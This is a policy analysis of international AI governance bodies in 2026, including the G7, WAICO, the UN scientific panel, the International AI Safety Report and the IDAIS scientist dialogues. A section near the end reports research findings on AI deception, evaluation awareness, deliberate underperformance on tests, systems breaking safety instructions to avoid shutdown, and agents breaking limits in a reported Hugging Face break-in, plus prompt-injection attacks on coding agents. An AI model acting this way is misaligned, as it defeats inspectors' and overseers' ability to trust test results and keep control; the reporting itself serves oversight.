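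The correction explains why access and jobs were added to the agenda, but not why the Seoul thresholds were dropped, since ministers could have discussed both. American policy is the more likely explanation, because a common threshold implies that somebody should act when a model crosses it. Good technical institutes did not make up for dropping the thresholds, because only governments working together could complete them.

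The Fudan researchers are not neutral. They fault Western governments for playing down safety and welcome a new stage of "equal emphasis on development and security", the Chinese government's preferred balance. But they don't treat development as a substitute for safety, and they recommend clear red lines on security.

### The G7 and the price of access

The G7 dealt with frontier AI before the summits did. In October 2023, two days before Bletchley, its leaders published a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. They asked developers to look for and reduce risks before and after release. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, later began to collect companies' reports on how they follow the code. By 2026 the seven had less in common. *G7 Summit Set to Kick Off Amidst Allies' Widening Rift* (Scott, 2026)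 describes three plans published on successive days in early June. The White House ordered measures to protect national security from the most advanced models, but set no mandatory rules for their developers. The European Commission proposed ways to depend less on American technology. Canada promised closer alliances and public investment in its own AI infrastructure.

The G7 leaders met at Evian, in the French Alps, from 15 to 17 June. In their joint statement, they asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and labour markets, according to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. These risks are real but mainly economic, so an assessment of them would not have to consider whether a model could escape its developer's control.

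Much of the discussion at Evian was about access to American models. A week earlier President Trump had told Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using its most advanced models, citing national security. The concern was that Mythos, an Anthropic model that finds software flaws so that defenders can repair them, could help attackers equally well. The leaders discussed a scheme to restore access for "trusted partners", either countries or companies, so they could strengthen their cyber defences. Executives from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google joined the leaders for lunch.

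The scheme would make the G7 a club in the economist's sense, with a valuable benefit that the United States, as host, could withdraw. It might make cooperation on safety easier, because the United States could demand good security from its partners in return. But the United States would set most of the conditions, since a partner that relies on American permission for its cyber defences is in a weak position to insist that American developers accept outside tests.

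### A stability board for AI

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, suggested a more ambitious use of the group in September 2026. He favoured an AI safety board modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors global finance and recommends improvements. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed the idea with his G7 counterparts on 22 September. Solomon said a "technology stability board" would evaluate models before release to make sure they were "aligned" with what they are supposed to do, as The Canadian Press reported in Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. He thought safe AI would "require global regulation in the sense of model testing and evaluation".

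The two men described rather different bodies. The Financial Stability Board brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators. It watches for dangers that cross borders and agrees on standards, which its members apply at home. It has no legal power over banks and does not approve their products. A board that examined each frontier model before release would work more like a drug regulator. It would need its own engineers and computers, or those of national institutes. It would also need access to unreleased models and a rule about what happens when a model fails the examination.

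A board modelled on the financial one would be easier to set up, because each government would keep its own authority. It could compare national tests, publish warnings and ask members to explain why they had not followed its advice. It would not stop a dangerous release in a country whose government ignored it. A testing board could stop such a release only if governments agreed in advance to act on its findings, and Solomon has not said they would.

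Access is the harder problem, because most of the models that such a board would test are American, and in June Trump wanted to keep out foreign nationals, which would include Canadian and German testers. On the day Solomon spoke to his counterparts, Trump repeated his opposition to regulation in a speech at the UN. Canada had pulled out of trade talks with the United States the month before. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was more welcoming and said that Europe would work with Canada and others on evaluating models, early warnings and AI security.

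The AI board's membership is also undecided. Solomon took the idea to the G7, but a few days earlier he had also convened ministers from the G20, a larger group that includes China, India and Brazil, to talk about safety. The board could start small and expand, as the financial board did, with a few governments that trust one another building the test methods first. The G7 set up a small forum on financial stability in 1999, and the G20 later turned it into today's board and brought in China and other large economies. But that happened only after the worldwide banking crisis of 2008, and an AI board might also stay small until a crisis.

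Asked whether Canada was leading the effort, Solomon pointed to domestic legislation and to 150 million dollars for Bengio's work on safer AI, according to Global News' *Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety, minister says*. Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026) reported that on 3 December he called the board urgent and wanted to "set something up very quickly", but would not confirm that it would exist. He spoke a few days after an attack on Canadian government systems that affected at least 4,600 people and organisations, and which the government said was AI-enabled. Also on 3 December, he announced 2 million dollars for the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research on cyber defence, a good deal less than a board that tested every frontier model would need.

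### How WAICO came about

Li Qiang, China's premier, proposed a world AI cooperation organisation on 26 July 2025, when he opened the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai (China Daily, *China proposes global cooperation body on AI*, 2025). The Chinese government published its Global AI Governance Action Plan at the same event. Representatives of 29 countries signed the organisation's founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Until then, no country other than China had formally announced that it would join, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*.

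Ten of the 29 founders are in Africa and twelve in Asia. The others are Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela, according to the list in 360.ru's *Россия и КНР создали организацию по сотрудничеству в области ИИ*. No G7 or EU country signed, nor did India. Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, only Brazil, China, Indonesia and Kenya were among the founders.

Eight more countries, including Brunei, Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed at the end of July, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 9 November the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, and its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said more would be welcome.

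A signature usually expresses a government's intention to join, and the government becomes legally bound when it ratifies or formally accepts the agreement. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Guo said that China was the first country to ratify it and that the next task was to get the organisation running, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). Russia's government accepted the agreement by decree. Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gave 26 November 2026 as both the date the agreement takes effect and the date of the Russian decree, so the date may apply to Russia alone.

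### What the founders agreed to

The founders created an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter but is not part of the UN, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. China is the depositary, which means it keeps the official text of the agreement and receives other countries' notices that they have accepted it. According to Клерк.ру, members are to share experience and technology, coordinate their national strategies, start joint research and education projects, and bring AI into industry and medicine.

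The Chinese ministry's announcement covers the organisation's aims and seat, but not its organs, voting rules or budget. For those, readers have to consult the agreement itself, which Russia's foreign ministry has published. The rules matter more than usual because China is far ahead of the other members in AI. If decisions require consensus, any member can block them, including China and smaller countries such as Lesotho, whereas under majority voting the smaller countries could in theory outvote China. Much would then depend on who pays, since an organisation that relies on one government for its building, staff and computing power rarely goes against that government for long.

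The organisation's published safety aims are broad. The ministry wrote that it should help AI develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". Russia's government listed promoting safe, ethical and trustworthy AI as an aim, according to Tatar-inform's *Кабмин РФ принял соглашение о создании всемирной организации по ИИ*. Kazakhstan's government went a little further. It expected members to develop common approaches to governance, standards and safe development, for civilian purposes only, according to Mail.ru's *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту*. The UN Dialogue's mandate is also limited to civilian AI. None of these aims would by itself oblige a member to test a model, report an incident or hold back a dangerous system.

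The Chinese government was more specific in its Action Plan of 2025, which proposed timely risk assessments, a system for testing AI and managing it by level of risk, and the sharing of information about threats and emergency responses. WAICO's members could turn these proposals into a working programme, but the priorities Guo has named so far are practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South (a common name for developing countries).

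### The case for WAICO

At a press conference on 17 June 2026, the last day of the Evian summit, the Chinese government described WAICO as a response to the Global South's call to bridge the digital divide, CGTN (2026) reported. President Xi Jinping used similar terms when he announced the organisation's creation a month later.

In an interview translated by Pekingnology, Yang Qiaochu of People's Daily told Xue Lan about an Ethiopian representative at the Shanghai conference who valued Chinese AI because it could support Amharic, which Yang said had more than 100 million users. Ethiopia is a founding member of the Shanghai organization. Xue said that perhaps only China and the United States have the resources to build the largest models, but that every country can find uses for them.

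Xue also openly acknowledged that China could gain. Chinese companies may install AI systems and build infrastructure in member countries, and what they learn there could improve the use of AI in China. The offer can still be good for the recipients, but a member may hesitate to criticise the safety of systems it depends on. Malaysia, another founder, could face this problem. The Fudan report describes the country's AI infrastructure as sovereign, although it runs on Chinese AI chips and models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The same researchers warn that cooperation should not create new dependencies.

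Guterres attended the signing. The next day he called WAICO a "natural development" of an AI governance initiative Xi had launched in 2023, as quoted in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He added that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" and that every nation needs a seat at the table. His presence gave the founders some of the standing that a small forum usually lacks, but his argument better supports the UN, where every nation already has a seat.

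### Does it rival the UN?

Xue acknowledged that some people suspect WAICO is meant to replace the UN in certain areas, and he called this a complete misconception. In his view, the UN has convening power and legitimacy, so a country that defies it faces moral condemnation, but many of its decisions still need somebody to carry them out. He sees that practical work as WAICO's role.

The division of labour is plausible for training courses and language models but less convincing for rules. If WAICO's members develop common approaches to standards and safety, as Kazakhstan's government expects, they will be doing what the UN Dialogue's co-chairs also hope to do, but with a different set of countries. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said in Shanghai that WAICO could become a leading institution that shapes the future of global AI, a larger ambition than carrying out the UN's decisions.

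China had also endorsed a principle that counts against creating a new body. According to the Fudan report, the leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China, Russia and Brazil, rejected fragmentation and duplication in global AI governance in July 2025 and reaffirmed the UN's central role. Li proposed WAICO less than three weeks later. A defender of WAICO could fairly object to a double standard, since the G7 had been running its own process since 2023 and nobody accused it of replacing the UN. But that doesn't make the two groups' rules any easier to reconcile.

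For frontier risks, a split between WAICO and the G7 may be a bigger worry than rivalry with the UN. Each group is built around one of the two countries with nearly all the frontier developers, and part of its appeal is access to that country's technology. If the two groups adopt different tests and definitions, a warning from one may mean little to the other. Companies in countries that buy from both sides would also have to satisfy two sets of requirements.

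### Where the hosts of frontier developers sit

The table includes Britain and France alongside the United States and China because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and Mistral, a smaller developer, is based in Paris. Outside the UN, the United States and China have both endorsed only the texts from Bletchley and New Delhi. The Bletchley text, endorsed by 28 countries, acknowledged a danger of catastrophe. The New Delhi text, which needed the agreement of about 90 participants, was milder.

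| Forum | United States | China | United Kingdom | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Dialogue (open to all UN members) | May attend | May attend | May attend | May attend |
| Bletchley, 2023 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, 2024 (leaders' and ministers' texts) | Signed | Did not sign | Signed | Signed |
| Paris, 2025 | Did not sign | Signed | Did not sign | Signed |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
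| G7 | Member | Not a member | Member | Member |
| WAICO | Did not sign | Signed and ratified | Did not sign | Did not sign |

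## Scientific assessment for governments: the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report

Governments in all of these forums need scientific evidence to govern AI well, but clear evidence may arrive only after the chance to act has passed. Researchers call this the evidence dilemma. The UN Panel described it when it released its first report on 1 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026, press release). Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace laureate who co-chairs the Panel with Bengio, told reporters that policy fails both when it waits for evidence and when it acts without it, according to a machine-generated United Nations transcript.

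Governments have more reason to act early when they can't count on timely evidence, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a danger is real with probability *p*. A government can take precautions now at cost *C*, or wait and take them only if clear evidence appears. If the danger is real and the evidence comes too late, the country suffers harm *H*. Let *r* be the chance that evidence of a real danger comes in time. The average loss from waiting is then *p* × (*rC* + (1 − *r*)*H*), and acting now is better when *C* is less than that. If *p* is 10 per cent and *r* is 90 per cent, early precautions are worthwhile only if the harm would be more than 91 times their cost. If *r* is 50 per cent, the threshold falls to 19 times.

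Two groups of scientists try to supply governments with evidence on AI. One is the UN Panel, and the other writes the International AI Safety Report, which the governments at Bletchley commissioned in 2023. Diplomats and researchers compare both with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

### The climate panel as a model

The IPCC has advised governments since 1988, and nearly all of them have belonged to it. Its authors do no new research for it. They assess what other scientists have published, in a procedure with six steps:

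1. Governments agree on the outline of a report.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate scientists. The IPCC's bureau, a group of scientists whom the governments elect, chooses the authors, who work unpaid.
3. The authors write a first draft, and other experts comment on it.
4. The authors write a second draft and a short summary for policymakers. Experts and governments comment on both, and the authors have to answer every comment.
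5. Governments comment on the final draft of the summary.
6. Delegates meet the authors and approve the summary line by line. The authors can refuse a change that contradicts the full report, but a few delegations can hold up a sentence for hours.

For the 2021 volume on physical science, 234 authors from 66 countries cited more than 14,000 works and addressed over 78,000 comments.

The main benefit is that governments accept the findings. In August 2021 the IPCC's member governments, including the large oil exporters, approved a sentence calling it "unequivocal" that humans have warmed the planet. Their negotiators could hardly dispute the point afterwards. Acceptance can still lapse when a government changes. American delegates had approved that sentence, but in January 2026 the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave the IPCC.

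Securing this acceptance takes time and sometimes requires cutting content. A full cycle takes six to seven years, while the corresponding body for biodiversity needs about three, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Approval has also become harder as climate change has become more politicised. In Berlin in 2014, delegates removed charts from a summary because the charts grouped countries' emissions by income. They stayed in the full report, which fewer people read.

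Six years would be far too long for AI. One study cited in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) found that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, it would double ten times in six years, a more than thousandfold increase. The trend may well slow, but a summary that governments had approved line by line would probably describe systems no longer in use.

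### How the UN chose 40 scientists

The UN accepted applications from 25 September to 31 October 2025. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the UN's *FAQ* on the Panel, so about one in 65 succeeded. The ITU, the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and UNESCO, the agency for education, science and culture, reviewed the candidates, according to Guterres in *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. He then proposed 40 names to the General Assembly, taking account of expertise, region, gender and government nominations.

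The Assembly approved the whole list on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to two, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. The Pioneer's *UN panel on impact of artificial intelligence* reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with Russia and China.

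The American delegate called the Panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The United States also complained that the selection was not transparent, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the Russian nominee because of his links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank.

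The members are 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries. The United States opposed the appointments but has two nationals on the Panel, as do China and Germany. The rules allow no more than two per country. Most members work on AI or its applications, but the Panel also includes economists, doctors and a philosopher. They serve in a personal capacity until February 2029 and must disclose any potential financial, professional or personal conflicts of interest.

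### What the Panel may do, and how it works

The General Assembly asked the Panel for an annual report that draws together existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military. The members can also publish shorter briefs on single topics. They are not supposed to tell governments what to do. The UN calls the Panel an "early-warning system", but because it only assesses existing research, it will usually warn of dangers that others have already noticed.

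Reporters at the July launch pressed the co-chairs about the ban on recommendations. One asked why they had not proposed an international body to examine models before release, given that the US government had just blocked and then restored access to two Anthropic models. Another pointed out that climate scientists had spent decades describing climate change without much effect. Bengio replied that facts and preferences are different, and that "when they mix, the truth gets distorted". He gave the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries as an example. Ressa added that the US and Chinese governments can both use the report because it makes no recommendations.

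The members did not always keep to this rule. In the United Nations report, they wrote that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems. They also came close to recommending the UN, which had appointed them, when they called a UN platform "one promising option" for regular talks between developers, governments and scientists.

The Panel first met online on 3 March and elected its co-chairs. In April the members met in Madrid, which the United Nations described as their first in-person meeting. They held more than 60 virtual meetings, and Ressa said they wrote the report in about a month and a half. UN staff organised the work and helped with the drafting, but the UN neither reviews nor approves the findings. The members approved the text by "broad consensus", and none of them has to endorse every point. Ressa described the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling",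 because contested claims needed more evidence and negotiation. If the report doesn't warn about a subject, the members may have disagreed about it.

The UN had announced the Panel's first annual report for July 2026. The members published a preliminary report instead, and the first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

### What the preliminary report found

The members' central finding is that AI capabilities are advancing faster than the ability to measure or govern them. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be very hard for AI, the top score rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. On GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level scientific reasoning, the best models now answer about 95 per cent of questions correctly, up from 36 per cent in 2023.

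However, such scores are becoming less informative. A model may have memorised published answers, and once several models score almost perfectly, a test can no longer distinguish between them. Developers also design most safety tests, and government experts mainly receive the results developers choose to share. In 2025, 91 per cent of notable models came from private companies.

The members' main security example was Anthropic's Mythos, which can help attackers as well as defenders. After Mozilla began using advanced models to check its Firefox browser, it fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. AI systems are also targets. In one study, instructions that attackers hid in material read by AI programming agents made the agents run malicious commands in up to 84 per cent of attempts. The members also found no scientific guarantee that agents will follow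 their instructions, and no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems.

They gave nearly as much space to benefits and everyday harms. Doctors in India used AI to screen over 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes, and thousands kept their sight because a network of clinics could treat them afterwards. In a 2025 experiment, nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye practised mathematics with or without AI. Those with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better in practice than those without AI, but worse in a later test. Those with a tutor program that gave only hints and guided steps did 127 per cent better in practice, and their later results suffered less. One system translated "intravenous antibiotics" into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, as "intravenous insecticides".

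The members acknowledged gaps in the evidence. They think AI is lowering the expertise needed to make biological weapons, but they do not know by how much, or under what conditions this could lead to a deliberate pandemic. On jobs, they cited an American study in which employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 15 per cent relative to other workers, but Danish data showed almost no effect. They counted more than 40 kinds of governance instrument, from laws to company codes, but found little evidence on whether any of them work. They could not compare the environmental costs of different systems because there is no agreed standard for measuring them.

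The text shows signs of haste. In the summary, the members wrote that more than 60 per cent of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but their section on the economy gives roughly 60 per cent, for the United States only, compared with 1940. They also wrote in the summary that automated laboratories make materials discovery more than ten times faster, but in the main text the tenfold gain is in the amount of data the laboratories produce. Neither error affects the findings on risk, but the summary is the part ministers are most likely to read, and a round of outside review like the IPCC's would probably have caught both.

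### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is older than the Panel and has a narrower subject. Bengio has chaired it from the start. His team published an interim version in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025. Two shorter updates followed in autumn 2025, one on new capabilities and one on safeguards. The second full report appeared in February 2026. The British government hosts and pays for the staff who support the writers.

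More than 100 independent experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), including an advisory panel with nominees from the EU, the OECD, the UN and over 30 countries, among them Britain and China. According to the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*, the nominees advise the chair but have no veto, and nominating an adviser does not mean a government accepts the findings. The United States backed the first edition but declined to back the second. The procedures also require the writers to explain where and why experts disagree, so readers can see minority views that a consensus text might leave out.

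The International AI Safety Report concentrates on "emerging risks" at the frontier of general-purpose AI, because the evidence dilemma is worst where scientists understand least. It leaves most of the broader effects on society to others. The report found solid evidence of harm from AI-generated media and from the use of AI to find security flaws, but much weaker evidence on other risks. On biological weapons, it said that several companies had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. The UN Panel's conclusion is compatible with this, but the report's account of what companies tested and what they did next is more useful to a regulator.

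The 2026 edition covers evidence only up to December 2025. If the trend the Panel cited continued, the length of the software tasks that leading systems could complete had probably at least doubled by the time the UN Dialogue met seven months later.

### The three procedures compared

| | IPCC | UN Panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the scientists | The bureau, from nominees of governments and observers | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | The chair picks the writers; governments nominate advisers |
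| Who approves the text | Governments approve the summary line by line | The members, by broad consensus | The chair, after hearing the advisers |
| Scope | Climate change | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI |
| Speed | Six to seven years per cycle | Yearly, with briefs in between | Roughly yearly, with occasional updates |
| Funding | Mainly contributions from governments | The UN, with gifts from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund | The British government |
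| May it recommend policy? | No | No | No |

None of the three bodies of work, the UN panel's, the International AI Safety Report and the IPCC's, is allowed to recommend policy. Their procedures differ most in who approves the text. Only the IPCC lets governments block wording, and it is also by far the slowest.

### One finding in both reports: deceptive behaviour

The UN Panel defined deception as an AI system systematically misleading people or other AI systems about its knowledge, plans or capabilities. The definition does not require intent. This avoids a philosophical argument about whether AI systems can intend anything, since a false test result is a problem for an inspector whatever caused it.

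Deception is especially problematic when a model also has evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise that it is being tested. Such a model could deliberately underperform on a test, either because a person has instructed it to or by its own choice. An inspector might then wrongly conclude that the model cannot help make a weapon.

The *International AI Safety Report* treated the issue mainly as a problem for testing. It found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities before release. It was more cautious about loss of control, saying that current systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities but not enough to escape human control, and that experts disagreed about how likely that was in future.

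Five months later, the UN Panel drew a stronger conclusion. It wrote that people observe deception "increasingly" in practice, and that existing oversight cannot adequately manage the risk of losing control of agents. Its evidence does not fully support the word "increasingly", because it cited a 2024 survey of AI deception, which could not document an increase over the following two years. The report's summary is more careful and places the cases in which systems broke safety instructions to avoid a shutdown "in laboratory settings". For evaluation awareness, the Panel cited a 2025 study, which found that language models often detect when they are being evaluated.

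Researchers set up many of these experiments to tempt a model into misbehaving, so the results show what a model can do but not how often it would do it in ordinary use. An inspector still needs to know that a good test result is genuine, and neither group of scientists found a reliable way to make sure of that.

The Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI disclosed within weeks of the Panel's report, bore directly on the question. It was evidence from outside the laboratory that agents will break limits to complete a task, although escaping from a test is not the same as deceiving the testers. It came too late to be included in either report. The Panel could assess it in a brief before 2027, but control over agents is not among the topics its members have announced so far, which include the environment, child safety and governance instruments.

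### The design debate of 2024

The division into a broad UN report and a narrow one on frontier risks resembles a plan from before the Panel existed. In July 2024 the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative convened experts to discuss how the world should assess the risks of AI. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) concluded that no single institution could do it. A body that includes every country is slow and has to cover many topics. A report that relies on peer-reviewed research misses the latest information, much of which companies keep secret.

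They proposed two reports. The UN would produce a broad one over several years, with governments deeply involved, much as they are in the IPCC. Independent scientists would write a narrower one every year about the risks of advanced AI. This report could be hosted by the network of national AI safety institutes, the OECD or the International Science Council, a worldwide association of scientific bodies. The two groups would share some advisers and staff but remain separate, and the British-led process would continue until other processes were well established.

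Governments adopted about half of this proposal. There are two reports, a broad one from the UN Panel and a narrow one, the International AI Safety Report, which has a UN nominee among its advisers. Britain still supports the narrow report, and none of the three suggested hosts has taken it over. At the UN, governments kept the broad scope but rejected the rest of the design. The Panel reports every year, and governments have no part in writing or approving its text.

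Pouget and colleagues had warned against that combination, fearing that a scientist-led UN report would dilute the content on AI risks and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving governments. The preliminary report partly confirms their concern about dilution. Security shares one of seven domains with the environment, and the section on children's rights is about as detailed as the one on loss of control. But the members did write of possible "catastrophic outcomes" in their summary, where readers can easily see it.

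Guterres defended the panel's broad scope in *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*. He told the members that their mandate ran from frontier systems to effects people already feel, because AI will shape security, human rights and development together. A broad report also gives the many governments that put building AI capacity first a reason to read about loss of control. Scientists concerned mainly with frontier risks still have good reason to want a separate report, because a 40-member panel that covers farming, schools and elections has little time for the details of testing.

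The same division of labour is a partial answer to the complaint about duplication. The United Nations describes the Panel as the first global scientific body devoted to AI, and contrasts its continuing work with "one-off reports or time-limited initiatives". That is unfair to the Safety Report, which has appeared in two full editions, although the Report does depend on the goodwill of one government, while the Panel has a mandate from the Assembly. Two groups can also check each other's work, but less well if one relies on the other. The Panel cited the Safety Report on the evidence dilemma, alignment failures and the lack of independent safety tests, so governments should not count agreement between the two on these points as two separate confirmations.

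### Who might influence the scientists

In the 2025 negotiations, countries disagreed about how much influence governments should have over the Panel. Tony Oweke of the Council on Foreign Relations represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. He writes that the bloc wanted governments to have a larger part in nominating experts and some say in how the Panel runs, while richer countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence. Scientists lose credibility if governments can edit their findings, but governments may ignore a report that takes no account of their circumstances. The eventual compromise lets governments vote on the Panel's members but not on the text of its reports. Governments can therefore dismiss an unwelcome finding more easily than if their own delegates had approved it.

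Both sides worried about the influence of companies. Four of the 40 members hold their main jobs at large American technology firms, and Oweke doubts that the Panel can stay free of the industry's influence. Its defenders can point to the disclosure rules and argue that a panel without anyone from industry would know even less about models that companies keep private. Four members also cannot block a text that needs only broad consensus, though they could soften wording about their employers.

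Governments also tried to limit the UN's influence, because UN agencies compete for money and for mandates on AI. According to Oweke, governments did not want the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to be the only office supporting the Panel. That office now coordinates the secretariat, with staff from the ITU and UNESCO. The same three bodies reviewed the candidates. The drafting staff come from the United Nations University and take instructions on substance only from the Panel, which limits UN influence over the text more than over the choice of who writes it.

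Bengio's double role is harder to judge. He chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the Panel. He also helps to lead LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI, and campaigns publicly for stronger precautions. If he misjudges a risk, both reports could repeat the error, and a government that distrusts him may dismiss both. But sharing a chair is an easy way to get the coordination between the two groups that Pouget and colleagues wanted, and he cannot write either report alone. The Panel's members elected him, Ressa has equal standing as co-chair, and more than 100 experts work on the Safety Report.

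Clear rules would help more than a new chair. The Assembly's resolution left the Panel's procedures largely open, and on the day of the vote Britain asked the members to agree on and publish procedures for handling evidence and differences of opinion. In their preliminary report, the members gave the number of their meetings but did not explain how they settled disagreements. If they explained this in the 2027 report, readers could judge how much any one member, including Bengio, had shaped a finding.

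## Scientists' own talks across borders

Members of the UN Panel may not recommend policy in its reports, but they are free to do so elsewhere. In April 2026, about six weeks after the Panel elected him co-chair, Bengio asked governments to require tests of some AI models and, where necessary, delay their release. He did so in a statement he signed in London at the fifth meeting of IDAIS, the unofficial talks between Chinese and Western scientists.

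A professor can suggest a compromise that her government is free to ignore if it is received badly and adopt if it is received well, whereas a diplomat's suggestion in official talks is treated as an offer. *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* (Xu and Sun, 2024) adds that unofficial participants can discuss sensitive subjects more flexibly. That flexibility still matters now that Washington and Beijing have an official dialogue. Neither government's announcement of the dialogue mentioned American export controls on AI chips or Chinese companies' copying of American models, which the Center for AI Safety's *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* counts among the most contentious AI issues between them.

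Unofficial talks can also continue when official ones stop. IDAIS met in Venice, Shanghai and London during the long gap in official US-China talks on AI after the May 2024 meeting.

### What Pugwash achieved

People who argue that such meetings can matter usually cite the Pugwash conferences, whose clearest contribution concerned nuclear tests. In the early 1960s the United States wanted inspectors to visit Soviet sites where instruments had picked up suspicious tremors, because an underground explosion can look like an earthquake. The Soviet government considered this spying. At a Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists suggested sealed automatic stations, or "black boxes", which would record tremors without any foreign staff. Within months the Soviet government offered to accept three on its territory.

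An idea from an unofficial meeting had become part of a government's negotiating position, but the two governments still disagreed about how many inspections to allow. They left underground tests out of the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, so they no longer needed the black boxes.

Historians also credit Pugwash with helping to bring about the 1972 treaty that limited defences against ballistic missiles. At meetings during the 1960s, American scientists argued that such defences would only make each side build more missiles. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected this argument in 1967, but his government signed the treaty five years later. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), which draws on Soviet archives and interviews, the political scientist Matthew Evangelista concluded that contacts between scientists helped to change Soviet policy.

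There is good evidence that ideas travelled through Pugwash, but much weaker evidence that the treaties depended on it. Missile defences were expensive and might not have worked, which gave both governments other reasons to limit them. Many of the scientists also advised their governments directly, so it is hard to separate what Pugwash added from what they would have argued without it.

### How IDAIS works

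Four computer scientists convened the first meeting: Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University. FAR.AI, an American AI safety research non-profit, organised the meeting, according to its *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). The Safe AI Forum, which began as a FAR.AI project, now organises the meetings with a different partner in each city. In London, its partner was Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative.

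The participants are mostly senior computer scientists and governance specialists. A few come from companies, including Anthropic and the Chinese developer Zhipu, and some are former officials, such as Fu Ying, once China's vice-minister of foreign affairs. The distinction between official and unofficial talks is not always clear, since an assistant chief executive of Singapore's digital regulator signed the Venice statement and two people from a research academy under China's industry ministry signed the Shanghai one.

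In Venice, the participants spent the first day discussing early-warning thresholds, national safety institutes, verification and international governance. They turned these discussions into a statement and presented it to a group of policymakers the next day, according to IDAIS's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024). In London, they drafted and signed a statement over three days, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Neither account covers who writes the first draft or how the group settles disagreements.

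The five meetings so far, with the number of signatories listed in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* for the first four, are:

- Ditchley Park, October 2023: 19 people call for compulsory registration of the most capable models and ask developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.
- Beijing, March 2024: 24 people propose red lines for AI development.
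- Venice, September 2024: 31 people call AI safety a "global public good" and propose that countries prepare jointly for emergencies.
- Shanghai, July 2025: 32 people warn that some AI systems already undermine their makers' attempts to control them, and ask governments to require safety evaluations.
- London, April 2026: the participants warn that AI will help criminals and terrorists carry out cyberattacks and, later, biological attacks.

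The scientists' statements reach officials through direct presentations and through participants who already have access to government. In Beijing and Shanghai, the scientists presented their statements to senior Chinese officials and company executives. IDAIS reported that the officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm", but this is the organisers' own description, and enthusiasm doesn't commit officials to anything. The organisers' accounts of the first four meetings mention no comparable session with serving officials in Washington, where scientists have had more persuading to do since 2025. Among the participants with access to government is Xue Lan, who advises China's State Council and signed the statements from Beijing, Venice and Shanghai.

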